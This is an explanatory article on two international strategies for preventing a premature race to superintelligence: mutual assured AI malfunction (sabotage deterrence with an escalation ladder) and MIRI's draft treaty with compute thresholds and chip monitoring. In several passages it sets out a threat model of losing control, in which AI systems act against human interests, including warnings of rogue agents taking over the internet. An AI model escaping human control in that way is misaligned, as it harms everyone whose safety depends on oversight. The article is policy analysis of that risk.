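# Negotiated halts and sabotage deterrence as strategies for superintelligence

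## What problem are the two strategies meant to solve?

Negotiated halts and sabotage deterrence are two kinds of strategy for keeping any state from rushing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In a negotiated halt, states agree to stop AI development that leads toward it and check one another's compliance. Under sabotage deterrence, each state holds back because it expects rivals to disrupt a project that threatens them. The best-known form is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear standoff. Supporters of both strategies worry that a hasty superintelligence project could endanger every country, including those with no part in it.

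### How superintelligence might arrive

Developers train today's AI systems by using specialised chips to process huge amounts of data and adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a system behaves. The processing power for this is called compute. The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (four trillion trillion), according to figures in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Strategists are interested in compute because it is physical. A leading model needs thousands of expensive chips that few companies can make, and states can hope to count, watch or disable them. Better algorithms also matter because they allow a training run of the same size to produce a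 more capable system.

The route to superintelligence that causes the most alarm is using AI to do AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. They imagine a developer making 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. In theory, the copies would do the work of a million top researchers working around the clock. Hendrycks and colleagues then assume that overall progress speeds up only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

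The tenfold figure is an illustrative assumption, and nobody has measured it. Research also needs experiments, and copying the researchers does not supply the compute to run them. But if research did run ten times faster, a six-month head start would be worth five years of progress at the old pace, so small leads might matter a great deal.

### Why one state's project concerns every state

If the project succeeds and its owner keeps control of the result, the owner might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from a lesser advantage, "subnuclear dominance". A cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure would give its owner only subnuclear dominance, because the victim would still have its nuclear weapons. A monopoly would require something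 that neutralises those weapons, such as sensors that expose submarines in the open ocean, a way to locate every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that stops a retaliatory strike.

Some of these may prove impossible. The United States spent heavily on missile defence in the Cold War and never got an impermeable shield. The argument for taking the danger seriously is that superintelligence would speed up all military research at once, so a rival could not tell which breakthrough to prepare for. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the feasibility of a decisive strategic advantage among its assumptions. To feel threatened, a rival government need only find such an advantage credible and see that it could do little once the advantage existed.

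The project could fail because its owner loses control, meaning that an AI system acts against human interests in ways humans cannot stop. A system's goals emerge from training and are not written by developers, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can yet look at the weights and tell how the system would act in circumstances unlike its training. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start a recursion at full speed, partly because current safeguards are only somewhat reliable and partly because nobody can rehearse the later stages without risking loss of control. Barnett and Scher think that loss of control is the default outcome of any superintelligence built soon, and that it would probably end in human extinction.

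These views come from people who have built strategies around the danger, and opinion in the wider field is milder. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, which means most put the chance below 10%. Even a chance of a few per cent would be an extraordinary risk for one government to impose on all the others.

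Rivalry plausibly raises the risk further. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this threshold and warn that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk if the alternative looked like defeat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes both dangers in a game-theoretic model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans at most intellectual tasks. If the leader succeeds, the follower's payoff falls to roughly zero. If the leader's system has the wrong goals, the follower still suffers the full harm. The near-zero payoff is a harsh assumption, but it helps explain why a state that is behind might refuse to wait.

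### Why stopping alone does not solve it

A government that takes all this seriously could stop its own companies, but companies in other countries would carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China together, with nothing to bind the rest of the world, would probably last a couple of years, until another country caught up. The six-month figure fits a finding by the research group Epoch AI, cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Both figures measure the time to reach the present frontier, and nobody knows how far beyond it superintelligence lies.

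Company leaders face the same limit. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, called for a slower pace but conceded that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slowed any further, Amodei wrote in an essay quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. Each developer can therefore believe the race is dangerous and still conclude that leaving it would change little.

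Winning the race is not an obvious way out either. A crash programme to reach superintelligence first would look to rivals like a bid for domination, and the winner's success is one of the two outcomes they fear. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that China would sit idle while the United States ran such a programme. The problem is therefore how to give each state some reason to believe that the others will hold back too.

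### Restraint by threat and restraint by consent

Deterrence means discouraging an act by changing what the actor expects to result from it. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the actor in response, as nuclear powers do when they promise to retaliate. Both kinds usually need a red line, which is the act that the deterring side says will trigger a response.

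*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a compact formula for the nuclear case. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the upfront cost of acting. Take I as 1 and D as 100. At even odds of disarming the enemy, the prize must be worth more than 102. At odds of one in ten, it must be worth more than 910, and as the odds approach zero no prize is large enough. This is how secure retaliatory forces keep the peace.

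The same model does not work for AI, because a state that has lost the race can no longer punish the winner. If so, a deterrent threat has to take effect before the project is finished. MAIM therefore relies mainly on denial, through sabotage that would keep the project from succeeding, although Hendrycks and colleagues also allow for punishment through threats against targets unrelated to AI.

A negotiated halt relies instead on consent, backed by verification, which is how states confirm that others are keeping the agreement. Verification methods range from inspections and satellite images to monitoring devices on the chips. Each state holds back because it has accepted a rule and can see others following it.

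Both strategies use inspection, and both may end in force. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. Scher and colleagues would have the members of their agreement disrupt a superintelligence project if sanctions and other pressure failed. Under their agreement, a state normally refrains from building superintelligence because it has promised to, whereas under Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy it refrains because it expects to be attacked.

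Hendrycks and colleagues reject what they call the moratorium strategy. They argue that militaries want the hazardous capabilities a pause would forbid, and that a treaty without verification or the threat of force would soon collapse. That seems a strong objection to a voluntary pause, but a weaker one to the kind of halt that Scher and colleagues propose, which includes both verification and the threat of force. The dispute over that kind of halt is about whether verification would work and whether governments would ever sign. Barnett and Scher worry that a sabotage strategy would require rivals to see into each other's projects so clearly, and be able to stop them so dependably, that they might have to cooperate extensively anyway. The arrangement would then start to resemble a halt.

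### Where the proposals came from

Both strategies have precedents in nuclear policy. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have placed atomic energy under international control. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made an early call to halt AI development in 2023. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *Time* magazine, he called for a complete shutdown, backed by a willingness to use force, and wrote that nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

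MAIM followed in March 2025, proposed by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They were responding in part to a congressional commission that had suggested a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence a few months earlier. Critics replied quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists several of the replies in its footnotes, including a 2 April post by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work" and an 11 April post by David Abecassis of MIRI on the changes MAIM would need to work as a deterrent.

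In May 2025 Barnett and Scher, also at MIRI, compared the two strategies and firmly favored a halt. Abecassis then helped to write MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to cap the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. Abecassis and the other co-authors accepted that the political will for it did not yet exist.

### The position in December 2026

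By December 2026 no developer had announced a superintelligence or reported handing all of its research over to AI, but the heads of the leading projects were openly alarmed. Amodei warned in September that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months, and within hours the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the call for a slower pace. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, name the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Donald Trump. Later that month the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for serious incidents. Such a channel lets each government warn the other but does not oblige either to stop anything. The dialogue's name could mislead because the White House now uses "super intelligence"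 for AI in general, as Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had been established.

A halt or a threat of sabotage could supply that obligation only if rivals can detect a forbidden project within its breakout time, the time a state would need to reach a dangerous system after it starts to cheat or leaves an agreement. Incentives matter as much, since a state that sees a violation coming must still make restraint more attractive to its rival than superintelligence. Both strategies also carry a risk of war, which Barnett and Scher rate as low under a halt and high under threats of sabotage, though these are their own judgments and they favour the halt. Washington and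 Beijing have little trust in each other, so a strategy that can work without much of it has an advantage. Finally, a strategy has to last, and better algorithms and more widely available chips could undermine it by bringing superintelligence within reach of projects too small for anyone to find.

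## How would deterrence by sabotage work?

MAIM starts from Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction that if a state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would want to disable its project and would have the means to do it. They expect that a state which foresaw this would hold back. They call any action that disables a rival's AI project a "maiming attack", whether it involves malware or a missile. They also propose ways to keep the standoff from turning into a war.

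### Why a state would hold back

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* (2025) starts its case for the strategy with the threat that a superintelligence project poses to rivals, whether it succeeds or its developers lose control. A government can therefore decide to act without settling whether superintelligence is controllable. Officials who dismiss the risk of rogue AI would still have to fear a rival that controls a superintelligence. Promises of good behaviour would not reassure them much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that Russia would take comfort in an American assurance of peaceful use. Even the project owner's allies would have reason to worry about a loss of control.

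Some dangerous capabilities would not provoke sabotage between great powers. In a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the example of an AI with expert knowledge of viruses. Such a system would mostly help terrorists, so the great powers share an interest in keeping it from them. An AI that could find nuclear submarines, however, might provoke sabotage.

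An intelligence recursion might produce many breakthroughs like that at once. Hendrycks and Khoja treat it as the main red line and think that crossing it would clearly justify disruption. They reject "AGI" as a red line because the term is too vague, but they do not think a line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, but no rival seems eager to test the threshold. A recursion would be harder to notice than a collapsed power grid, though, because it would take place inside a company's computers and might look much like ordinary research with AI assistance.

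Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals could act on their fear. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to hide or bury. They also describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

A state could try to protect its data centres by building them deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Engineers would have to cool an enormous supercomputer in a confined space and replace its chips when better ones came out. Insiders and hackers could still reach the system, and rivals would have years to disrupt construction.

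Iranian attacks in the Gulf have since supported the claim about physical vulnerability, giving good evidence that a missile or drone can disable a data centre. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The attacks forced the sites offline and interrupted banking, payments and delivery services. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that they were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. But Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so the strikes are weak evidence that a government would launch a similar attack on a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime.

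A state that knows its rivals are willing and able to sabotage its project should expect to lose it before it is finished, and so has little reason to pay for it. The more success would be worth, the more certain of failure the state must be before it is deterred. If success would be worth ten times the project's cost, a government that weighed only the expected return would go ahead if it saw a better than one in ten chance of finishing. If success were worth a hundred times the cost, a chance slightly above one in a hundred would be enough. Sabotage would therefore have to be very dependable, because a prize large enough to alarm rivals can justify the project even at a small chance of success. The risk of losing control of a superintelligence strengthens deterrence by making success less attractive, provided the builder believes the risk is real. Critics such as Wildeford and Delaney,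 in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that sabotage would be dependable enough.

When several states are in this position at once, each can restrain the others without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think the states need only recognise their situation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an outside assessment of the case for racing, describes how this would change the incentives. In a race, each side tries to slow its opponent and speed itself up, but the paper predicts that both sides would slow down under mutual deterrence.

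### The escalation ladder

A state that wants to stop a rival has options well short of bombing. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange them in an escalation ladder, a list of responses ordered from mildest to most severe. Cold War strategists drew up similar lists to think through how a crisis might become a nuclear war.

Espionage is the least escalatory step. A government can use it to learn which projects exist, how far along they are and whether any deserves a stronger response, without disabling anything. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little justification for spying, since watching rivals' technology is part of their job even when the stakes are low. Hendrycks told Frazier that American AI is "basically an open book" to China.

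The next option is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers interfere with a project so that training goes badly and the finished system performs worse than expected. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the precedent of Stuxnet, malware that secretly damaged equipment in Iran's uranium enrichment programme and came to light in 2010. The results of AI training are hard to predict, so a developer might blame the failure on bad luck. That makes covert sabotage one of the less provocative ways to delay a project, but it also limits the deterrent effect, because a developer who blames bad luck will try again.

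On the third rung, a state launches an overt cyberattack that disrupts a data centre or the services it depends on. The victim now knows that somebody objects strongly enough to act. The harm may also spread, for example to a city's residents if the attack hits an electricity supply they share with the data centre.

Strikes on the data centres themselves are the fourth rung. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine that some leaders might consider them if all milder measures had failed, on the grounds that letting one state dominate or destroy the world would be worse. They think the strikes would probably be unnecessary, and Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in the interview with Frazier. That may be right for a state with good cyber capabilities, but a state without them would reach this rung sooner.

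The most escalatory option is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens targets unrelated to AI or falls back on its existing escalation plans for other conflicts. Such threats could in principle deter a project that nobody can attack directly, but by then the dispute would be an ordinary great-power crisis, with all its dangers.

Barnett and Scher describe a similar ladder, with attacks on data centres and the destruction of chip supply chains near the top. Destroying supply chains would be much broader than disabling one project. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so an attack on the supply chain would hurt many countries, perhaps including the attacker.

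Hendrycks and Khoja want a state to climb the ladder gradually, so that each step conveys growing alarm and a readiness to go further. They would tie the most severe threats to the riskiest methods, above all recursion, in the hope of steering the rival towards safer ones. A rival that pressed on would have to spend money on protection that could have gone to research. If it also refused to negotiate or to open its project to inspection, other states would learn a good deal about its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that MAIM would be useful even against a state that was not deterred. That may be so, but slowing a rival down and learning its intentions achieves much less than stopping it.

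### Keeping the standoff stable

A world in which states sabotage one another's AI projects whenever they feel threatened sounds unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose several measures to make the threat of sabotage clearer and to limit the damage if a state carries it out.

The first is to declare the ladder in advance. Each side should know that the other is ready to maim a dangerous project, and that the other knows the same about it. A threat cannot restrain a government that has never heard it, and an unexplained cyberattack might look like the start of a war. As of July 2026, the United States had declared no such ladder. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy as "a significant gap in U.S. strategy". But under the strategy it recommends, Washington would threaten sanctions and diplomatic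 consequences against states that steal or sabotage American AI. That policy would punish maiming attacks, so the United States could adopt it in full and be no closer to accepting that its own projects should stay vulnerable.

States could also develop more ways to disable a project by cyberattack. This would expand their arsenals, but it is meant to be stabilising because a government that has only missiles must either launch one or do nothing.

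Another proposal is to build large data centres far from towns, so that an attack would endanger fewer people. In the interview with Frazier, Hendrycks compared this to "city avoidance", the nuclear planners' idea of aiming at military bases and sparing cities. The benefit also depends on the power supply, because an attack on a remote data centre could still affect a city that shares its grid.

The most contentious measure concerns hardening, which means protecting AI projects against theft, sabotage or attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their defences against each other's long-range missiles. A country that could shoot down most of an enemy's missiles might be tempted to strike first, since it would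 have less to fear from retaliation. Its rival might feel pressure to strike before the defences were ready. By staying vulnerable, both sides made a first strike less attractive. A fortified data centre would have a similar effect to missile defences, because its owner could start a recursion with less fear of interruption, and even a rumour of one might alarm rivals into acting early.

*Against racing to AGI* gives a further reason to avoid hardening. If projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, these milder options would stop working, and deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone. Each government would then have to either tolerate a rival's project or bomb it.

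The analogy with the ABM Treaty is helpful but imperfect. Missile defences need large radars and launch sites that satellites can see, but much of an AI project's protection is software and staff procedures, which are hard to observe from outside. Companies also want good security for commercial reasons, whereas missile defences had no commercial use. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, and it is doubtful that an understanding about data centres could last as long.

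The proposals still call for some security at AI companies. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), Hendrycks's commentary on the strategy, recommends security that would keep out terrorists and disloyal insiders, and gives lower priority to the far harder task of keeping out a superpower. Hendrycks argues that superpower-proof security would take years and make American companies less competitive. A company would therefore want enough security to stop a criminal gang from stealing its model, but not so much that a foreign intelligence service couldn't see what it was doing. Nobody has shown that a company can deliberately keep its security at that level, and a company that keeps improving its defences against thieves will also become harder for foreign agencies to penetrate.

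If data centres are vulnerable to sabotage, a frightened government might attack one that only runs chatbots. The remedy is inspections, which states would demand under threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding military preparations. The owner of a harmless data centre would have good reason to let inspectors in, since a clean result would protect the site from attack.

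A human inspector looking for violations would also see trade secrets and perhaps military ones, so Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest giving part of the job to AI. The inspecting system would examine code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was keeping to the agreed limits. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* reduces this report to a single bit, a yes or a no. The idea is speculative, as its proponents accept. Both sides would have to trust that the AI was competent and that nobody had tampered with it, and a yes alone would be weak grounds for calling off an attack. Still, a government that would never admit foreign engineers might accept a program whose output it could restrict to one word.

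The last measure is to stop AI chip smuggling. Threats deter only actors who have something to lose and weigh consequences, which may not be true of a terrorist group or a reckless regime. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to track advanced chips from sale to disposal, so that only governments that others can deter are able to run a dangerous project.

Chip control also links MAIM to the rest of the *Superintelligence Strategy*, which has two parts besides deterrence: nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards against misuse into AI systems. Competitiveness aims to build national strength by making AI chips at home in case a war over Taiwan cuts off supply, adopting AI in the armed forces, writing laws for AI agents and managing the disruption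 from automation. Chip control is the only element of these two parts that sabotage deterrence needs, but competitiveness supports the overall bargain by giving states something to compete over while they leave superintelligence alone. Hendrycks told Frazier that the rivalry could continue in fields such as robotics, chips and drones without upsetting the balance of power.

### A forecast or a recommendation?

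MAIM combines two claims, and the evidence for each is quite different. The descriptive claim is that states are already in a position where any bid for superintelligence would provoke sabotage. The normative claim is that they should accept and preserve this position.

The claim that MAIM is the default regime is stronger in some texts than in others. In the expert version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as today's default regime. In the executive summary, which Hendrycks reproduced in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, states are "already approaching" such a dynamic. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (2025), an op-ed for a wider public, puts it in the future: "we expect it will become the default regime". Hendrycks was more cautious still with Frazier, saying that he was describing where the world might be later and that China was not yet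 talking in these terms. Barnett and Scher, who prefer a halt, say only that such a regime "may be a default".

The cautious versions are easier to defend. States have often sabotaged rivals' military technology, as in the Stuxnet case, so it would not be surprising if they sabotaged rivals' AI projects too. But deterrence exists already only if leaders are holding back because they expect an attack, and none of these works gives an example. A reader's comment on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter relays an argument from the journalist Robert Wright. If AI is progressing as fast as forecast, a rational adversary should have begun sabotaging American projects by early 2025, yet no such campaign was apparent. This is only weak evidence against the strong version, because successful covert sabotage would not be apparent either.

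Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are describing a dynamic and do not advocate attacks. That fairly describes much of the paper, but they want governments to prepare for attacks and make the threat believable. In their op-ed for Time, they wrote that the United States "must make clear" that a destabilising project would provoke retaliation, and called for more cyberattack capability and more surveillance of rival programmes. One supporter, in a statement published by the Center for AI Safety, urged policymakers to put the whole strategy into action.

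A commenter who otherwise praised *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* complained that it presented outcomes its authors wanted as inevitable, as if to bring them about. The complaint has some force. Planning for sabotage is only prudent if sabotage is bound to happen, but if it isn't, a government that announces it is ready to sabotage its rivals is making a choice and may be creating the hostility it claims to be managing.

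Hendrycks and Khoja later distinguished more clearly between the default, which they call "unstructured preemption", and a version made safer by the stabilising measures. In the default, frightened states attack without warning or agreed limits. The simplest form of MAIM would need no new treaties, while more stable forms would include verification and enforcement. They use this distinction to answer critics who say that MAIM would be dangerous, arguing that much of the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This answer works if the only alternative is a race without rules, but it does not show that MAIM would be safer than a negotiated halt, which would also replace the race.

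### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks told Frazier that he chose the acronym MAIM largely to allude to mutual assured destruction (MAD). He was thinking of shared vulnerability. The great powers can already wreck one another's power grids and financial systems, and they mostly refrain. MAIM would add AI projects to the things each side could damage, and it would leave nuclear deterrence in place.

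MAD rests on retaliation, however, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme before it could produce a weapon. They therefore object when critics test MAIM against the conditions for MAD. A state that sabotages an unfinished AI project is not answering an attack, so by their account it does not need the secure retaliatory forces that MAD depends on.

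They also argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, which means working out who carried out an attack. In a nuclear standoff, an attacker that could stay anonymous might hope to escape punishment. But a government considering a superintelligence project can be deterred just by expecting that somebody will disable it, since the loss is the same whether the saboteur is China, Russia or an unknown group.

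This seems right about the decision to start a project. Anonymous sabotage may be enough to stop one, but attribution becomes important again once states use the ladder to communicate, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. If Beijing sabotages a project early to show that it is alarmed and might do worse next time, the rival has to know that Beijing did it. A victim that guesses wrong might also retaliate against an uninvolved country.

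The proposal's wording has not always distinguished pre-emption from retaliation. In the conclusion of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state seeking a monopoly on power can expect "a retaliatory response", and the op-ed in Time also uses the word "retaliation". The later essay's account fits the rest of the argument better, since a response that came after a rival had superintelligence would probably come too late. Government officials might take the two words to imply quite different policies, because retaliation responds to something that has already happened, while pre-emption requires them to judge how close a project is to danger and act on that judgment.

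MAIM is also meant to serve for a shorter time than MAD, which has helped to prevent nuclear war for many decades. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off superintelligence and the conflict around it only for "some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify more reliably.

### How the standoff is supposed to end

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want to prevent superintelligence for ever. They hope that during the standoff, ordinary AI will make countries richer, and that leaders with more to lose will become more willing to cooperate. In a period of growth and reduced tension, states could begin a slow intelligence recursion supervised by several governments, accept only a low level of risk and negotiate how to share the benefits. Hendrycks stressed to Frazier that this would come "much later on".

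Supervision by several governments would address both original fears. A state with observers inside the project and a guaranteed share of the results would have less reason to expect to be dominated, and a slower pace would give researchers more time to notice if they were losing control. Neither protection would be complete, since observers might miss something and a promise to share benefits would be hard to enforce against whoever physically controlled a superintelligence.

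Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a natural route to that kind of cooperation. Governments have little reason to accept intrusive inspections for their own sake, but they might do so to avoid sabotage, and the same inspections could later support a formal agreement. Years of spying and sabotage could equally leave governments less willing to admit each other's inspectors. Before a joint recursion could start, governments would also have to agree on who supervises it, how fast it may go, how much risk is acceptable and who can order it to stop. A negotiated halt would require them to settle several of these questions at the outset.

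## How would a negotiated halt work?

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would supervise the halt, and either could block a medium-sized training run in any member country. The draft does not specify how much risk the world should accept before the halt ends, and they describe many of its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

The two governments would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could later admit other powers. A Coalition Technical Body would register chips, review training runs and update technical definitions, and either council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, its director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries would join without a vote on the council. Scher and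 colleagues argue that this reflects where the power in AI lies, and that a small council can react quickly. Those reasons might not persuade other governments to open their data centres to a body run by two countries.

Taiwan is an awkward case because it is the main chipmaker and its political status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear policy. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it follows its principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

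In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft of the proposal, Scher (2025) described a new international agency that would monitor chips itself, much as the IAEA monitors nuclear sites. The published version relies more on American and Chinese intelligence services, which would receive everything the technical body learned.

### The limits on training

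The draft sorts training runs by size. Anyone may do a run below 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and a larger one is illegal. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Without this limit, a developer could keep improving a powerful model from before the halt.

To get approval for a run in the middle band, a developer would have to estimate the size of the run and show the technical body its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to agree in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, so that the run could not benefit from forbidden research. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training, and could order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour.

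MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the limits apply to computation rather than to what an AI can do. It describes limits on capabilities as preferable, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, although this number is only a rough guide to capability because data and algorithms matter too.

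The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. A training run of that size would cost around a million dollars, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, used over ten times as much, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). MIRI does not consider these models dangerous in the relevant sense, but it wants a wide margin because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff. It also expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, during which better algorithms would make a 10²⁴ FLOP model more capable.

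MIRI still calls the limit a gamble. An approved run could produce superintelligence if less than 10²⁴ FLOP turned out to be enough, but if it took a thousand times more, the world would have given up a great deal of useful AI for no gain in safety. The evidence so far doesn't show which error is more likely, so the choice of limit depends mostly on how much worse one thinks it would be to set it too high than too low.

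### What sixteen chips can do

A limit on training is useful only if people cannot secretly ignore it, so the draft requires members to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a registered and monitored facility. The H100 is a common Nvidia AI chip that the draft uses as a unit for measuring other chips. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to that of a well-funded university lab, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals.

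How much could somebody do with sixteen chips and no inspector? An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in FP16, a number format common in AI training. Real runs use only part of that speed, so suppose they achieve half. Sixteen chips would then perform

16 × 989 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

At that rate they would reach 10²² FLOP in about 1.26 million seconds, or two weeks. Reaching 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long, which is about four years. Scher and colleagues give times half as long, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume a less precise number format in which the chips run twice as fast. The same calculation at the slower rate gives these times for other clusters:

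| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 64 years |
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| 100 | 2 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 3 weeks |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2 days |

The chip limit makes it impractical to use a cluster of legal size to break the main ban, because a single run would take two to four years and few people would wait that long. A run as large as GPT-4's would take at least forty years at the slower rate.

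The lower thresholds are much easier to cross. A developer with sixteen chips in an unregistered building could take a little over two weeks to finish a training run that legally needs approval. In a year, the same chips could do a run 25 times that size. Scher and colleagues think this is probably acceptable, since models trained with around 10²² FLOP had so far seemed harmless. The post-training limit looks like a more serious gap. Somebody could download a powerful open model, already far stronger than anything sixteen chips could produce from scratch, and train it past the legal limit in about five months.

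The chip limit also does not physically stop anyone from linking many small clusters over the internet, so the draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are and bans research on training across scattered sites. A government could also hide a thousand chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three weeks. The halt depends on inspectors and intelligence agencies finding those chips in time. Even the four-year figure is reassuring only while 10²⁴ FLOP remains too little to train something dangerous.

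### Tracking chips and restricting research

Members would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. Owners could keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they were and admit inspectors, while smaller clusters would move to shared facilities that their owners could use remotely.

Scher and colleagues' own timetable runs past this deadline. They expect authorities to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The smallest clusters could take two years. Most AI chips are in a few very large data centres, so most of the world's AI computing power would be monitored quickly. But a government could miss the legal deadline for small clusters without meaning to cheat, and its rivals would have to judge whether the delay was deliberate.

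At each registered site, inspectors would check that the chips were running permitted work and not training a forbidden model. They might use cameras, power measurements, or limits on the speed of connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections would hamper training but let a chatbot keep working. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

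New chips should be easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. Scher speculated in the talk that about three factories produce all the main processors. Inspectors would track chips from the factory to a registered site, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

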